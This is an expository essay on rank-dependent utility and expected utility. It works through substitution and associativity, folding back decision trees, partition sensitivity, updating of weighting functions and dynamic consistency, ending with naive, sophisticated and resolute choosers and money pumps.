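Teachers rely on associativity when they work out a school's average mark from its class averages, counting each class average once for every pupil in the class. This doesn't work with medians. The median of 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 is 5, but if we replace each of the first three numbers by their median, 1, the median of all five falls to 1.

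According to the theorem, a mean meets the three conditions if and only if it has the form

m = u⁻¹(p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ))

for some continuous, strictly increasing function u. Mathematicians call these quasi-linear means. If u(x) = x, the result is the arithmetic mean, and if u(x) = log x, it is the geometric mean. The formula is also the definition of a certainty equivalent under EU.

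We can see why by building u from the mean itself:

1. Consider lotteries that pay B with probability p and otherwise A. As p goes from 0 to 1, the mean rises from A to B.
2. For each amount x, let u(x) be the probability at which this lottery has mean x.
3. In any other lottery, replace each outcome x by a chance u(x) of B and otherwise A. The two have the same mean, so by associativity the mean of the whole does not change.
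4. The only outcomes left are A and B, and the total probability of B is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected utility.
5. By step 2, the mean of this lottery is the amount whose u equals that probability. It is therefore u⁻¹ of the expected utility.

For the person with square-root utility and amounts between 0 and 100, step 2 gives u(64) = 0.8 and u(4) = 0.2. An even chance of 64 or 4 becomes a 50% chance of 100, and its certainty equivalent is 25, as before.

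Step 2 requires every amount between A and B to be the mean of some lottery of this kind. Nagumo and Kolmogorov guaranteed this by assuming continuity, but Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014) point out in *Average Utility Maximization* that the other conditions already imply continuity.

Step 3 is the first to fail for the person who squares probabilities. She values a 50% chance of 4 at 1, so u(1) = 0.5 on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(4) = 1. In an even chance of 4 or 1, step 3 replaces the 1 with a 50% chance of 4, which gives a 75% chance of 4 overall. She values the original gamble at 1.75 and the new one at 2.25.

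If we read the mean as a certainty equivalent, associativity becomes the substitution property. RDU meets the first two conditions, so it must violate this third condition unless w is a straight line. A certainty equivalent that respects dominance and can replace part of any lottery without changing the value of the whole has to be an expected-utility one. As Fishburn and Wakker observe, Nagumo and Kolmogorov had worked out the mathematics of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory more than a decade early. De Finetti also proved, in two lines, the standard result for comparing two people's risk aversion, which Pratt and Arrow found again in the 1960s, but he did not mention that any of this was relevant to choice under risk.

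De Finetti also showed that the arithmetic mean is the only quasi-linear mean that doubles when all payoffs double and rises by 1 when all payoffs rise by 1. The certainty equivalents of the person with w(p) = p² do both, because her utility is linear. If they also had the substitution property, they would be expected values, and she would value an even chance of 4 or 0 at 2.

Berton, Doldi and Maggis (2024), in *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals*, drop the assumption that two risks with the same probabilities and payoffs have the same value. They imagine someone who can value a risk given any partial information about what will happen, and require that valuing those conditional values as a new risk always gives back the original value. If the valuation is also continuous and strictly increasing, it must be an expected-utility certainty equivalent, although the utility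 of an amount may depend on the state in which the person receives it.

### A price, an ingredient and a measure of goodness

An analyst who writes "worth 1" beside a gamble can mean that its owner would sell it for 1, that 1 can replace it in a larger calculation, or that it is exactly as good for the owner as 1. The analyst rarely needs to say which under expected utility, but does need to under rank-dependent utility.

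Under rank-dependent utility, a gamble's certainty equivalent is still the lowest price at which the person would sell it. If the gamble is all that she has at stake and its certainty equivalent is 1, she will accept any offer above 1 and refuse any offer below it. A sale exchanges the whole lottery for a sure amount, so it doesn't depend on whether that amount can replace the gamble within a larger lottery.

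The price assumes that she holds the gamble alone. Other holdings can change a selling price under EU too. Owning 576 raised the value of an earlier gamble from 25 to 49. Under RDU, other risks matter even to someone with linear utility. Suppose the gamble pays 4 on heads, and she also has a bet that pays 2 on the same toss. If the bet pays on heads too, she has an even chance of 6 or 0, worth 1.5. The bet alone is worth 0.5, so the gamble adds 1. If the bet pays on tails, she has an even chance of 4 or 2, worth 2.5, so the gamble adds 2 and selling it for 1 would leave her worse off.

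Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024) study hedges of this kind in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*. Their mixtures combine the payoffs of two risks state by state, as a portfolio does, and they express independence as a rule that any risk in a mixture can be replaced by its certainty equivalent. In rank-dependent theories with linear utility, the rule still holds for comonotonic risks, where there is least scope for hedging. Principi and colleagues prove that requiring the rule only for risks that move in opposite directions, together with their standard background assumptions, is enough to restore EU in full.

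Under rank-dependent utility, a certainty equivalent cannot reliably replace a gamble that is part of a larger one. Analysts make this replacement when they fold back a decision tree, working from the end to the beginning and replacing each chance node with its certainty equivalent. For the coin toss between a sure 1 and the gamble, whose certainty equivalent is also 1, folding back gives 1 instead of the correct 0.75. To get the right answer, an analyst needs the final outcomes and their probabilities, which the certainty equivalent leaves out.

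Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, show that a weak condition on folding back is enough to rule out RDU. In their example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on the weather and the size of the crowd. An analyst can draw the tree with the weather first, with the crowd first, or with all four combinations at a single node. They prove that if folding back gives equivalent results for all three trees, preferences satisfy independence. The proof does not require known probabilities. If the vendor squares probabilities, the order matters. With even, independent chances and a profit of 4 or 0 in warm weather, depending on the crowd, and 1 in cold weather, folding back gives 1 with the weather first and 0.625 with the crowd first.

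An analyst can keep both RDU and decision trees, but each way of doing so has a drawback. The economist Uzi Segal proposed treating a two-stage lottery as different from the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The person could then value the coin toss at 1 in two stages and at 0.75 in one. Sarin and Wakker accept that the order of events might influence people in a psychology experiment, but they object that in decision analysis the analyst often chooses the order arbitrarily. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen instead let the value of one branch depend on what the other branches contain. This gives consistent answers, but the analyst has to look at the rest of the tree to value a branch, much as the correct replacement for the gamble ranged from 0.50 to 1.67.

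Under RDU, the certainty equivalent still measures in part how good a prospect is. A prospect with a certainty equivalent of 2 is better for the person than one with a certainty equivalent of 1, which is exactly as good as a sure 1. Wakker, in his 1994 defence of RDU, argues for a utility function that measures the value of outcomes independently of risk. On this view, the utility of a prospect's certainty equivalent measures the prospect's value on the same scale as sure outcomes.

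Unlike EU values, RDU values do not average. Under EU, the utility of a coin toss between two prospects is halfway between their utilities, so a prospect's utility also determines what it contributes to any larger prospect that includes it. Under RDU, that contribution depends on the rest of the larger prospect. "As good as 1" correctly describes the gamble if it is everything the person faces, but that value is a poor guide to the gamble's worth as one possibility among several.

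### The reply that the loss is intended

A defender of RDU can answer that this is how the theory is meant to work. Sarin and Wakker note that the main purpose of alternatives to EU is to let mutually exclusive possibilities interact. A person who cares about the spread of her possible outcomes has to consider them all together, and replacing a gamble with a sure amount removes some of that spread.

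The coin toss has an expected value of 1.5, halfway between the sure 1 and the gamble's expected value of 2. The risk premium, the gap between expected value and certainty equivalent, is 0 for the sure 1 and 1 for the gamble. The coin toss has a premium of 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 average of those two premiums. The premium is higher because the person does not know which prospect she will get, and someone who dislikes spread has a reason to mind this uncertainty on top of the uncertainty within the gamble.

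The traditional answer to this defence is that the possibilities never occur together. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, because she can wear both. But nobody receives both the prize for heads and the prize for tails, so it is hard to see how one could affect the other's value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this argument, and Paul Samuelson wrote that "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'" convinced him of the independence axiom. The defender of RDU can accept that nobody receives both prizes and still say that the person has to choose before the toss, when both are possible. The two sides therefore disagree about whether her attitude to risk may concern the whole range of possibilities or only what happens in each.

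Allowing Allais's choices does not require the figure of 0.75, even if some loss of substitution is intended. By the theorem, any theory that departs from EU and respects dominance must violate substitution somewhere. But as Fishburn and Wakker note, one group of alternatives to EU keeps independence among equally good lotteries, a condition called betweenness. In those theories, a coin toss between two prospects worth 1 is always worth 1, and some of them allow Allais's choices.

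## Why decision weights break the law of total probability

An analyst who folds back a decision tree is valuing it in stages, first each branch and then the whole. Probability theory allows this for chances and averages, under three rules that are easy to confuse:

1. Probabilities of exclusive events add. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities.
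2. The law of total probability: the probability of an event is the average of its conditional probabilities over a set of exclusive and exhaustive cases, each counted according to its own probability.
3. The law of iterated expectations: the expected value of a quantity is the average of its conditional expected values over such a set of cases.

Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be wet or dry, a train has a 1/2 chance of being late in either weather, and a bet pays 4 if the train is late. The first rule gives the chance of a late train as 1/4 (wet and late) plus 1/4 (dry and late), and the second gives it as 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2. Both equal 1/2. The bet has an expected value of 2 in either weather, so by the third rule its expected value today is also 2.

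The person whose utility equals money and whose weighting function is w(p) = p² agrees with all of this, because her probabilities obey all three rules, but her weights don't. She gives a 1/2 chance of a late train a weight of 0.25. If she works case by case and replaces the probabilities in the second rule with weights, each kind of weather gets a weight of 0.25, lateness within it also gets 0.25, and the total is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125. The bet is worth 1 if she weights the overall chance of a late train and 0.5 if she works case by case.

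### Only a straight line obeys the law

No other curve would help. For the weights to obey the law of total probability, the weight of an event would have to equal the sum, over the cases, of the weight of the case times the weight of the event within it. Take three cases with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q, and an event that is certain in the first two and impossible in the third. Its probability is p + q, and since w(1) = 1 and w(0) = 0, the law becomes

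w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q)

So the second rule implies the first. If we divide a probability of 1 into n equal parts, each part must have weight 1/n, and m of them together must have weight m/n, so w(p) = p for every fraction. Any other probability lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and w is increasing, so w(p) = p there too. The only weighting function that obeys the law is therefore w(p) = p, which gives expected utility.

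A defender of RDU could object that this test is unfair, because the theory gives ranked cases decision weights that add up to 1. In the train example, the two kinds of weather would have weights of 0.25 and 0.75, giving the correct total of 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25.

It is correct only because the two cases are alike. If the train is certain to be late in wet weather and still has a 1/2 chance of being late in dry weather, the overall chance is 3/4 and its weight is 9/16. Wet weather is now the better case for someone holding the bet, so it has a weight of 1/4 and dry weather has 3/4. Working by cases gives 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. The bet is worth 2.25 when valued directly and 1.75 when valued in stages, so ranking the cases does not remove the discrepancy in this example.

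### Three ways to group one lottery

A lottery with three outcomes shows when the discrepancy appears. The outcomes are 4, 1 and 0, with a 1/3 chance of each, and their decision weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The value is 4 × 1/9 + 1 × 3/9 = 7/9. The person can also value two of the outcomes first, as an even chance of one or the other, and then put the result back into the lottery:

| Pair valued first | Value of the pair | Lottery that remains | Value of the whole |
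|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1.75 | 2/3 chance of 1.75, otherwise 0 | 7/9 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 1/3 chance of 4, otherwise 0.25 | 6/9 |
| 4 and 0 | 1 | 1 for certain | 1 |

With ordinary averages, the grouping makes no difference. For example, grouping 4 with 0 gives an average of 2, and a 2/3 chance of 2 with a 1/3 chance of 1 has a mean of 5/3. The other two groupings and the ungrouped lottery also have a mean of 5/3.

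Grouping the extremes makes the lottery look safe, because the pair is worth 1 and the remaining outcome is also 1, so the possible 0 no longer appears. Grouping the bottom pair has the opposite effect. It applies her pessimism once inside the pair and again to the whole lottery, so the final weights on 4, 1 and 0 are 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9. This grouping shifts a weight of 1/9 from the 1 to the 0.

Grouping the top two outcomes doesn't change their weights, because the square of a product is the product of the squares. When the gamble is evaluated directly, the 4 has a weight of (1/3)². In stages, the pair has a weight of (2/3)² and the 4 gets (1/2)² of that, which is also (1/3)² because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. In general, grouping at the top leaves the weights unchanged if w(q) × w(r) = w(qr) for all probabilities q and r. Among weighting functions, only powers of p have this property.

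Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2008), in *Parametric Weighting Functions*, derive the same class of functions from preferences. Under RDU, two equally good lotteries always remain equally good after each is mixed with the worst possible outcome in the same proportions exactly when w is a power function. This makes power functions convenient but empirically weak, since they can't produce the common ratio effect, where scaling down two chances of winning by the same factor reverses a preference.

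If we instead state the condition for the probabilities of doing at least as badly, Diecidue and colleagues show that it leads to w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ. For these curves, grouping at the bottom is harmless, but grouping at the top generally isn't. For both to be harmless, the curve would have to satisfy pᵃ = 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ for every p. When p is small, the right-hand side is roughly b × p, so a must be 1, and then b must be 1 too. This fully answers the defender's objection, because even when the cases are ranked, both groupings are harmless only if w(p) = p.

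With the inverse-S curves that experimenters usually find, valuing either the top pair or the bottom pair first changes the lottery's value. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, with their estimate of 0.61 for gains, the lottery is worth about 1.52 when valued directly. It is worth 1.16 if the person values the top pair first, 1.62 with the bottom pair first and 1.35 with the extremes first. Valuing the top pair first, which caused no error with squares, now causes the largest error.

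Philosophers call this partition sensitivity, because the value of a lottery changes with how someone groups its outcomes before valuing them. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, illustrate it with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and the same squared weights, where lumping the two lower outcomes together reduces the value from 5/9 to 4/9. This matters, they explain, because nearly everything we write down as an outcome is itself a gamble. "Gets the job", for example, covers good and bad colleagues, promotion and redundancy. Under expected utility, we can replace all of these with their probability-weighted average utility and get the same answer as a more detailed description would give.

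Under RDU, the value of a prospect can depend on how finely the analyst describes its outcomes. Lara Buchak replies that the theory applies only to final outcomes, described fully enough that nothing else about the world would change their value to the person. Her reply is consistent, and it makes 7/9 the right value if 4, 1 and 0 really are final. But it is demanding, since hardly any real calculation starts from outcomes like that. Thoma and Weisberg raise this objection to Buchak's own treatment of the Allais choices, where the "certain" million is a gamble over how the rest of a life turns out. Edward McClennen took the more permissive view that people have to stop somewhere, and that a person's outcomes are whatever she stops at. On that view, two people with the same utilities, probabilities and weighting function can value the same prospect differently because they stopped at different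 places.

### When valuation in stages works

Valuation in stages can still work. If the person squares probabilities and values the top pair first, she gets the right answer. She might also get it in other cases if she changed her weights after learning part of the result.

Economists have studied this for theories that attach weights directly to events, without stated probabilities. Yoo (1991), in *The iterative law of expectation and non-additive probability measure*, concluded that the law of iterated expectations holds only if the weights add up as probabilities do, and inferred that the market price of an uncertain asset may not reflect what the market knows about it. Dominiak (2013), in *Iterated Choquet expectations*, showed instead that the law can hold without additive weights. It still needs restrictions, one of which, according to Lapied and Toquebeuf (2013) in *A note on "Re-examining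 the law of iterated expectations"*, is that the original payoffs must be comonotonic with the conditional certainty equivalents that replace them.

Stomper and Vierø (2015), in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, settle the matter for RDU with known probabilities. In their model, a person first learns which of two events has occurred and later learns the outcome. She chooses only among prospects that rank the possible states alike. The law of iterated expectations holds if today's value equals the RDU value of a simple lottery whose two prizes are the values she would assign after each event. They prove that this happens only under two conditions:

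- One event dominates the other, so that every outcome in the good event is at least as good as every outcome in the bad one.
- She replaces her weighting function after learning which event occurred, by a rule that fits that particular division into events.

The lottery over 4, 1 and 0 shows why the first condition is needed. When the person groups 4 with 0, neither the pair nor the remaining 1 dominates the other. In the ungrouped lottery, the 4 and the 0 have a combined weight of 1/9 + 5/9 = 6/9. But in a lottery with two prizes, a 2/3 chance has a weight of 4/9 if it is a chance of the better prize and 8/9 if it is a chance of the worse one, neither of which is 6/9. Changing the weights inside the pair can't correct this, because it only divides the pair's total differently.

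When one event does dominate, the total is right and only the division within each event can go wrong. The good event, with probability g, occupies the part of the curve from 0 to g, and the bad event occupies the rest. The updated function takes the relevant part and stretches it to run from 0 to 1. (Stomper and Vierø weight from the worst outcome upward; the formulas here are converted to weighting from the best downward.) For a conditional probability r of an outcome or anything better, the new weight is:

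after good news: w(gr) / w(g)

after bad news: [w(g + (1 − g)r) − w(g)] / [1 − w(g)]

Suppose the person learns that she hasn't won the 4, which leaves an even chance of 1 or 0. If she applied p² afresh, the 1 would have a weight of 1/4. The second formula instead gives it a weight of (4/9 − 1/9) / (1 − 1/9) = 3/8. The remaining pair is then worth 3/8, and the whole lottery is worth 4 × 1/9 + 3/8 × 8/9 = 7/9, as it should be. This requires her to be less pessimistic about the remaining outcomes after the bad news. In the original lottery, the 1 and the 0 ranked below the 4 and had weights of 3/9 and 5/9, a ratio of 3 to 5, while applying p² afresh would make the ratio 1 to 3.

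Stomper and Vierø derive the updating rule from what the person imagines she would have received had the other event occurred. After bad news, she has to value her remaining prospects as if the good event would have produced the best possible outcome, and after good news, as if the bad event would have produced the worst. This keeps the remaining outcomes in their original places in the ranking. If she imagines anything in between, then for some weighting functions and utilities her updated preferences no longer fit RDU with the rescaled curve.

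They call the theorem an impossibility result because they treat these imagined outcomes as a fixed part of her preferences, like her utility function. In a fixed set, the same event is always the one that would have paid the best. The set therefore suits only one way of dividing up the future, and she will get the wrong answer with any other. Valuation in stages then works only for rare combinations of a person and a lottery. The result also applies separately to the gain and loss parts of cumulative prospect theory.

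The severity of this depends on the assumption that the imagined outcomes are fixed. If she could adjust them to each new piece of information, only the dominance condition would remain. Stomper and Vierø suggest looser assumptions about preferences as one way forward. They also note that Sarin and Wakker published a similar updating rule in 1998 and accepted that outcomes which can no longer happen would then matter to the person. Stomper and Vierø didn't want to accept this, because in the methods they were testing, the value of each branch depends only on what can still happen on it.

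### An option valued from the end backward

Those methods are standard in finance and in capital budgeting, where a firm may want to know how much waiting is worth before it makes an irreversible investment. Stomper and Vierø use the example of a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. The asset's value moves up or down at each of two dates. Anyone who exercises the option at the first date also collects a dividend. The analyst values the option by folding back from the final date.

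For example, suppose the asset is worth 4 and doubles or halves each period with equal probability. The option lets its owner buy the asset at 3, and the dividend is 1. The person with w(p) = p² plans to exercise early after a rise and to wait after a fall.

| First move | Second move | Final asset value | Payoff | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 16 | 16 + 1 − 3 = 14 | 1/16 |
| Up | Down | 4 | 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 | 3/16 |
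| Down | Up | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 5/16 |
| Down | Down | 1 | 0 | 7/16 |

The plan is worth (14 + 6 + 5)/16 = 1.5625 to her. If the analyst works backward and applies p² at every node, the calculation gives an option value of 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 2 = 5 after a rise and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 after a fall. The value today is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.4375, which is too low. With expected values, both methods give 4.25.

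The calculation fails because it uses the same weighting function at every node. The updating rule can correct it because the rise dominates the fall. After a rise, the better payoff keeps its weight of 1/4, since (1/16) / (4/16) = 1/4. After a fall, its weight should be (9/16 − 4/16) / (12/16) = 5/12. The option is then worth 5/12 after a fall and 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 5/12 = 1.5625 at the start.

A third date would also break the dominance condition. An asset that starts at 4, rises once and then falls twice ends at 2. If it falls once and then rises twice, it ends at 8. A first move up therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than a first move down. Any option whose payoff differs between 2 and 8 is outside the theorem's favourable case, and realistic trees have many more than three dates.

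This is a problem when working out what an option is worth to a particular person or firm. It matters less when traders can copy the option exactly by holding the asset and borrowing, because the cost of the copy fixes the price regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. But investment projects seldom have an exact copy for sale.

### Letting the weighting function vary with time and state

Ma, Wong and Zhang (2018) take up the looser assumption in *Time-Consistent Conditional Expectation under Probability Distortion*. They keep today's weighting function and ask which functions the person would need later for valuation in stages to agree with it. They let these later functions depend on the date and on the current state, such as the price of an asset.

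In their example, a quantity moves up or down by 1 at each of two steps, with even chances, so it ends at 2, 0 or −2. With w(p) = p², the direct weights on these outcomes are 1/16, 8/16 and 7/16. Using p² at each stage instead gives 1/16, 6/16 and 9/16, which again moves weight to the worst outcome. To restore the direct weights, the person must give an upward move at the second step a weight of 1/4 if the first move was up and 5/12 if it was down, the same numbers as in the option example.

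The construction extends to any number of steps. At each node, take w of the chance of being at the next upper position or higher one step later, and subtract w of the chance of being above the current node now. Then divide by the current node's own decision weight. After one move up and one down, for example, the result is (4/16 − 1/16) / (8/16) = 3/8. For the person with squared weights, a 1/2 chance of moving up needs these weights:

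| Moves so far | Weight of a move up |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| Up | 1/4 |
| Down | 5/12 |
| Two up | 1/4 |
| One up, one down | 3/8 |
| Two down | 13/28 |

The weights now behave like ordinary probabilities. Multiplying them along each path and adding over the paths to a position gives the position's original decision weight. Ma and colleagues therefore call them distorted probabilities and compare them to the risk-neutral probabilities that traders use to price options. The law of iterated expectations holds under them as it does under ordinary probabilities, so valuing in stages again gives the same result as valuing all at once. The method works with three or more dates, where Stomper and Vierø's dominance condition fails, because Ma and colleagues choose the later weights freely and don't derive them from what the person imagines about events that did not occur. They also extend the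 method to quantities that move continuously.

The repair covers only payoffs that depend on the final position and never fall as that position rises. The option with a dividend doesn't qualify, since it pays 2 or 1 at the same final asset value, depending on the path. A payoff that falls as the position rises, like that of a right to sell, needs a different set of weights. After a first move up, the better of the two remaining outcomes must have a weight of 1/4 for someone holding a right to buy and 5/12 for someone holding a right to sell, so a person who holds both can't use one weighting function for the two. For a payoff that rises in some places and falls in others, Ma and colleagues note that a suitable function may exist but would depend on the payoff, which they consider too specific to be useful.

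The branches also have to rejoin without crossing. Suppose a first move up leads to 2 or −1 and a first move down leads to 1 or −2, with even chances at each step. The four outcomes have direct weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 from best to worst, so 2 and −1 have a combined weight of 6/16. But the move up is one branch of a coin toss, so its weight can only be 4/16 or 12/16. The same problem arose when grouping 4 and 0, and no choice of later weights solves it.

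The new weights are also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may feel very differently about a catastrophe that could happen tomorrow and an equally probable one in ten years, so a weighting function could reasonably change with the horizon. *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (2020) also lets the function vary with time and cites empirical support for doing so. But evidence that weights change over time doesn't show that they change from 1/4 to 5/12 after one piece of bad news. Those numbers come from the requirement that the two calculations agree, and they depend on the probabilities in the tree as well as on the person.

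According to Ma and colleagues, He, Strub and Zariphopoulou showed that an investor whose weighting function can vary with time but not with the state of the market can be consistent only if the function belongs to one particular family or she holds no risky assets. Angoshtari and Duan (2024), in *Rank-Dependent Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, study an investor who can model the market only a short period ahead. They take a new weighting function as given each period and construct a criterion for judging her investments that fits it.

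Another response, proposed by Segal, is to treat the staged and one-stage versions as different lotteries whose values need not agree. Freeman (2017), in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, applies this approach to someone who already faces one risk, is deciding whether to take another, and uses RDU one stage at a time. The same person can then value the lottery over 4, 1 and 0 at 7/9, 6/9 or 1 without making an error, depending on which outcomes she groups into the same stage. An analyst who wants her certainty equivalent has to find out how she groups them, as well as her utilities, probabilities and weighting function.

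## Changed plans, unwanted information and repeated gambles

Someone who weights probabilities by rank can make a plan, see one of the events she allowed for happen, and then want to do something else. Allais's lotteries A and B produce this change of mind if the person makes her choice partway through the draw:

- With probability 0.89, she gets $1 million and has nothing to decide.
- With probability 0.11, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing.

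If she plans to take the sure million, she holds lottery A, which pays $1 million whatever happens. If she plans to gamble, she holds lottery B, which gives a 10% chance (0.11 × 10/11) of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

With Buchak's utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes and w(p) = p², A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9901, as before, so she plans to take the million. But if she reaches the choice and looks at the gamble by itself, it is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she now prefers to gamble.

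Her utilities and weighting function are the same as before. At the start, the 1% chance of nothing has a weight of 0.0199, about twice the weight of the 10% chance of $5 million. When she chooses, the 89% chance of $1 million is no longer in the ranking, so nothing has a weight of about 0.17 and $5 million has a weight of about 0.83.

Dynamic consistency means still preferring one's original plan when the time comes to carry it out. She is not dynamically consistent here if she considers only what can still happen. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, which is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name.

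The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that anyone who has both properties must satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this result the best argument for the axiom. We can see why the result holds by drawing a second tree, in which the 0.89 branch pays nothing instead of $1 million. The two plans are then Allais's lotteries C and D. Consequentialism requires her to make the same choice in both trees, because the same things can still happen once she reaches that choice. Dynamic consistency requires her plan in each tree to match the choice. So she prefers A to B only if she prefers C to D, which is what independence requires. The argument also assumes that she judges a plan only by the final probabilities of its outcomes. Anyone who makes Allais's choices must therefore violate consequentialism, dynamic consistency or this assumption.

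### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Philosophers distinguish three ways of acting when preferences change like this.

A naive chooser takes the next step of whichever plan looks best at the time, without asking whether she will carry it out. She plans to take the sure million, but gambles if she reaches the choice.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan she would actually follow. In this tree she foresees that she will gamble. She would rather not, but cannot prevent it.

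A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, so she takes the million.

Suppose we ask each of them for the certainty equivalent of the whole tree, and that utility rises in a straight line between nothing and $1 million:

| Chooser | What she does at the choice | Certainty equivalent she reports | Certainty equivalent of what she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gambles | $1,000,000 | $990,100 |
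| Sophisticated | Gambles | $990,100 | $990,100 |
| Resolute | Takes the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The naive chooser's figure correctly values her plan, but she won't follow that plan. She would turn down $995,000 for her place in the tree, although her later choices will leave her with something she now values at less than that. An analyst therefore needs to know how she will choose later, as well as her preferences at the start.

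Folding back the tree in the usual way replaces the choice with the gamble's value of 1.65. The tree is then worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, which is more than either plan is worth. A sophisticated chooser can reason backward to predict her choices, but she then has to value the resulting plan as a whole.

### Paying not to know

Under expected utility, free information can't make a person's prospects worse. She can always ignore it, and because a plan's value is the average of its values in the separate cases, choosing the best option in each case gives the best plan overall. Under RDU, choosing the best option in each case can produce a plan she dislikes.

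Suppose the person has to choose between A and B before anyone draws one of the 100 numbered tickets. Someone offers to tell her first, for free, whether the ticket is one of the 89 that pay $1 million either way. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she foresees that she would gamble if the answer were "no". Accepting the information would therefore leave her with B, so she refuses it and takes A. She would pay up to $9,900 to choose before learning the answer, because A less $9,900 is exactly as good to her as B.

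The information is accurate and needn't upset her. It has negative value only because of what she would do after learning it. A resolute chooser has no reason to avoid it, since she would take the million anyway. A naive chooser also sees no harm in it, accepts it and ends up with B.

### Ending up with less than she could have had

A trader can take money from the naive chooser without risk. Suppose the chooser holds B and pays the trader $1,000 to exchange it for A, which she prefers. If the ticket turns out to be one of the first eleven, she pays another $1,000 to exchange her sure million for the gamble. She now has what B would have given her, less $2,000. If the ticket is one of the others, she has $1 million less $1,000, whereas B would have paid the full million. On every ticket she does worse than if she had kept B. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

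The sophisticated chooser would see the second trade coming. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2015, in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, that she loses too. Briggs attaches a small bonus to the unwanted information. With a bonus of $1,000, the argument runs:

1. If she accepts the information and learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she will gamble.
2. Foreseeing this, she refuses the information and the bonus, and takes the sure $1 million. (B with the bonus is still worth less than 1 to her.)
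3. She could have accepted both and then taken the sure million, which would have given her $1,001,000 on every ticket.
4. It is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better whatever happens.

So her choice is irrational, although she foresaw everything correctly. The first step of this argument does not apply to the resolute chooser, because she would accept the bonus and still take the million.

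In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts the fourth premise and defends the sophisticated chooser by denying the third. At the start, the chooser can decide whether to listen, but not what she will do afterwards. Once she has listened, she no longer wants the million, so she can't choose the better plan at any point. Briggs replies that the plan is available to the chooser because she can perform every act in it, even if she can't choose it all at once.

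Buchak compares the person's earlier and later selves to two people playing a game. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, yet both would prefer a different pair of choices. Most game theorists call such a result unfortunate but don't call either player irrational. The comparison fits less well when one person loses the $1,000, and Buchak allows for this. She accepts that anyone who thinks a person's selves have a unity that separate people lack may do better to recommend resolute choice. But a defender of RDU can't both recommend sophisticated choice and hold that ending up with a dominated plan is always irrational.

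### Risks already borne

Another reply is that the person shouldn't forget the tickets that were not drawn. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism for people who don't maximise expected utility. If such a person has borne a risk that didn't materialise, the risk is gone in the sense that she has consumed it, but it can still affect what she wants next, just as what someone ate for lunch can affect what she wants for dinner.

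On this view, she keeps the 89% chance of a million in the calculation when she reaches the choice. She still compares 1 with 0.9901 and prefers the sure million. She has no reason to avoid information or refuse a bonus for accepting it, and the trader can't sell her the gamble. If the other branch would have paid nothing, she compares 0.0121 with 0.02 and takes the gamble.

The reply restores dynamic consistency, but two people with the same utilities, the same weighting function and the same two options can then choose differently because of prizes that neither can still win. It is also unclear how far back the calculation should go, since everyone has already faced many risks. The rescaled weights that make valuation in stages work depend on the past in the same way.

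### A dispute about exploitation

*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers can't be money-pumped, because they never depart from a plan. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that a money pump is usually defined as any case in which people pay for what they could have had for free, even though they knew beforehand which decisions they would face. The sophisticated chooser who pays $9,900 to choose before learning fits this definition, because she could have had the same sure million for free by listening and then taking it.

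The post's author conceded the point and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable. Sophisticated choice isn't exploitable under a narrower definition, which requires a series of trades that the person accepts one by one and that together lose her money. The disagreement repeats the one between Briggs and Buchak, because both depend on whether she "could have" followed a plan that she knew she would abandon.

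Thornley also raised a dilemma for resolute choice, which he took from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. If the resolute chooser still prefers the gamble when she takes the million, she is acting against her own preference, and if she no longer prefers it, she has changed her preferences, which doesn't defend the ones she started with. The author answered that some people's preferences are about the whole course of events from the beginning, so when they choose, they have no contrary preference to override or change. Another commenter was unconvinced, and compared giving up consequentialism to being money-pumped, because in both cases a person ends up with less money than they could have had.

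The author's answer is coherent, but if the person's preferences are only about whole plans, the certainty equivalent of 1.65 for the gamble by itself is a poor guide to what she will do when the gamble is part of a plan.

### One bet or a hundred

Resolute choice has done best so far because it avoids both the money pump and the dominated plan. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that resolute choice also removes most of the difference between RDU and expected utility.

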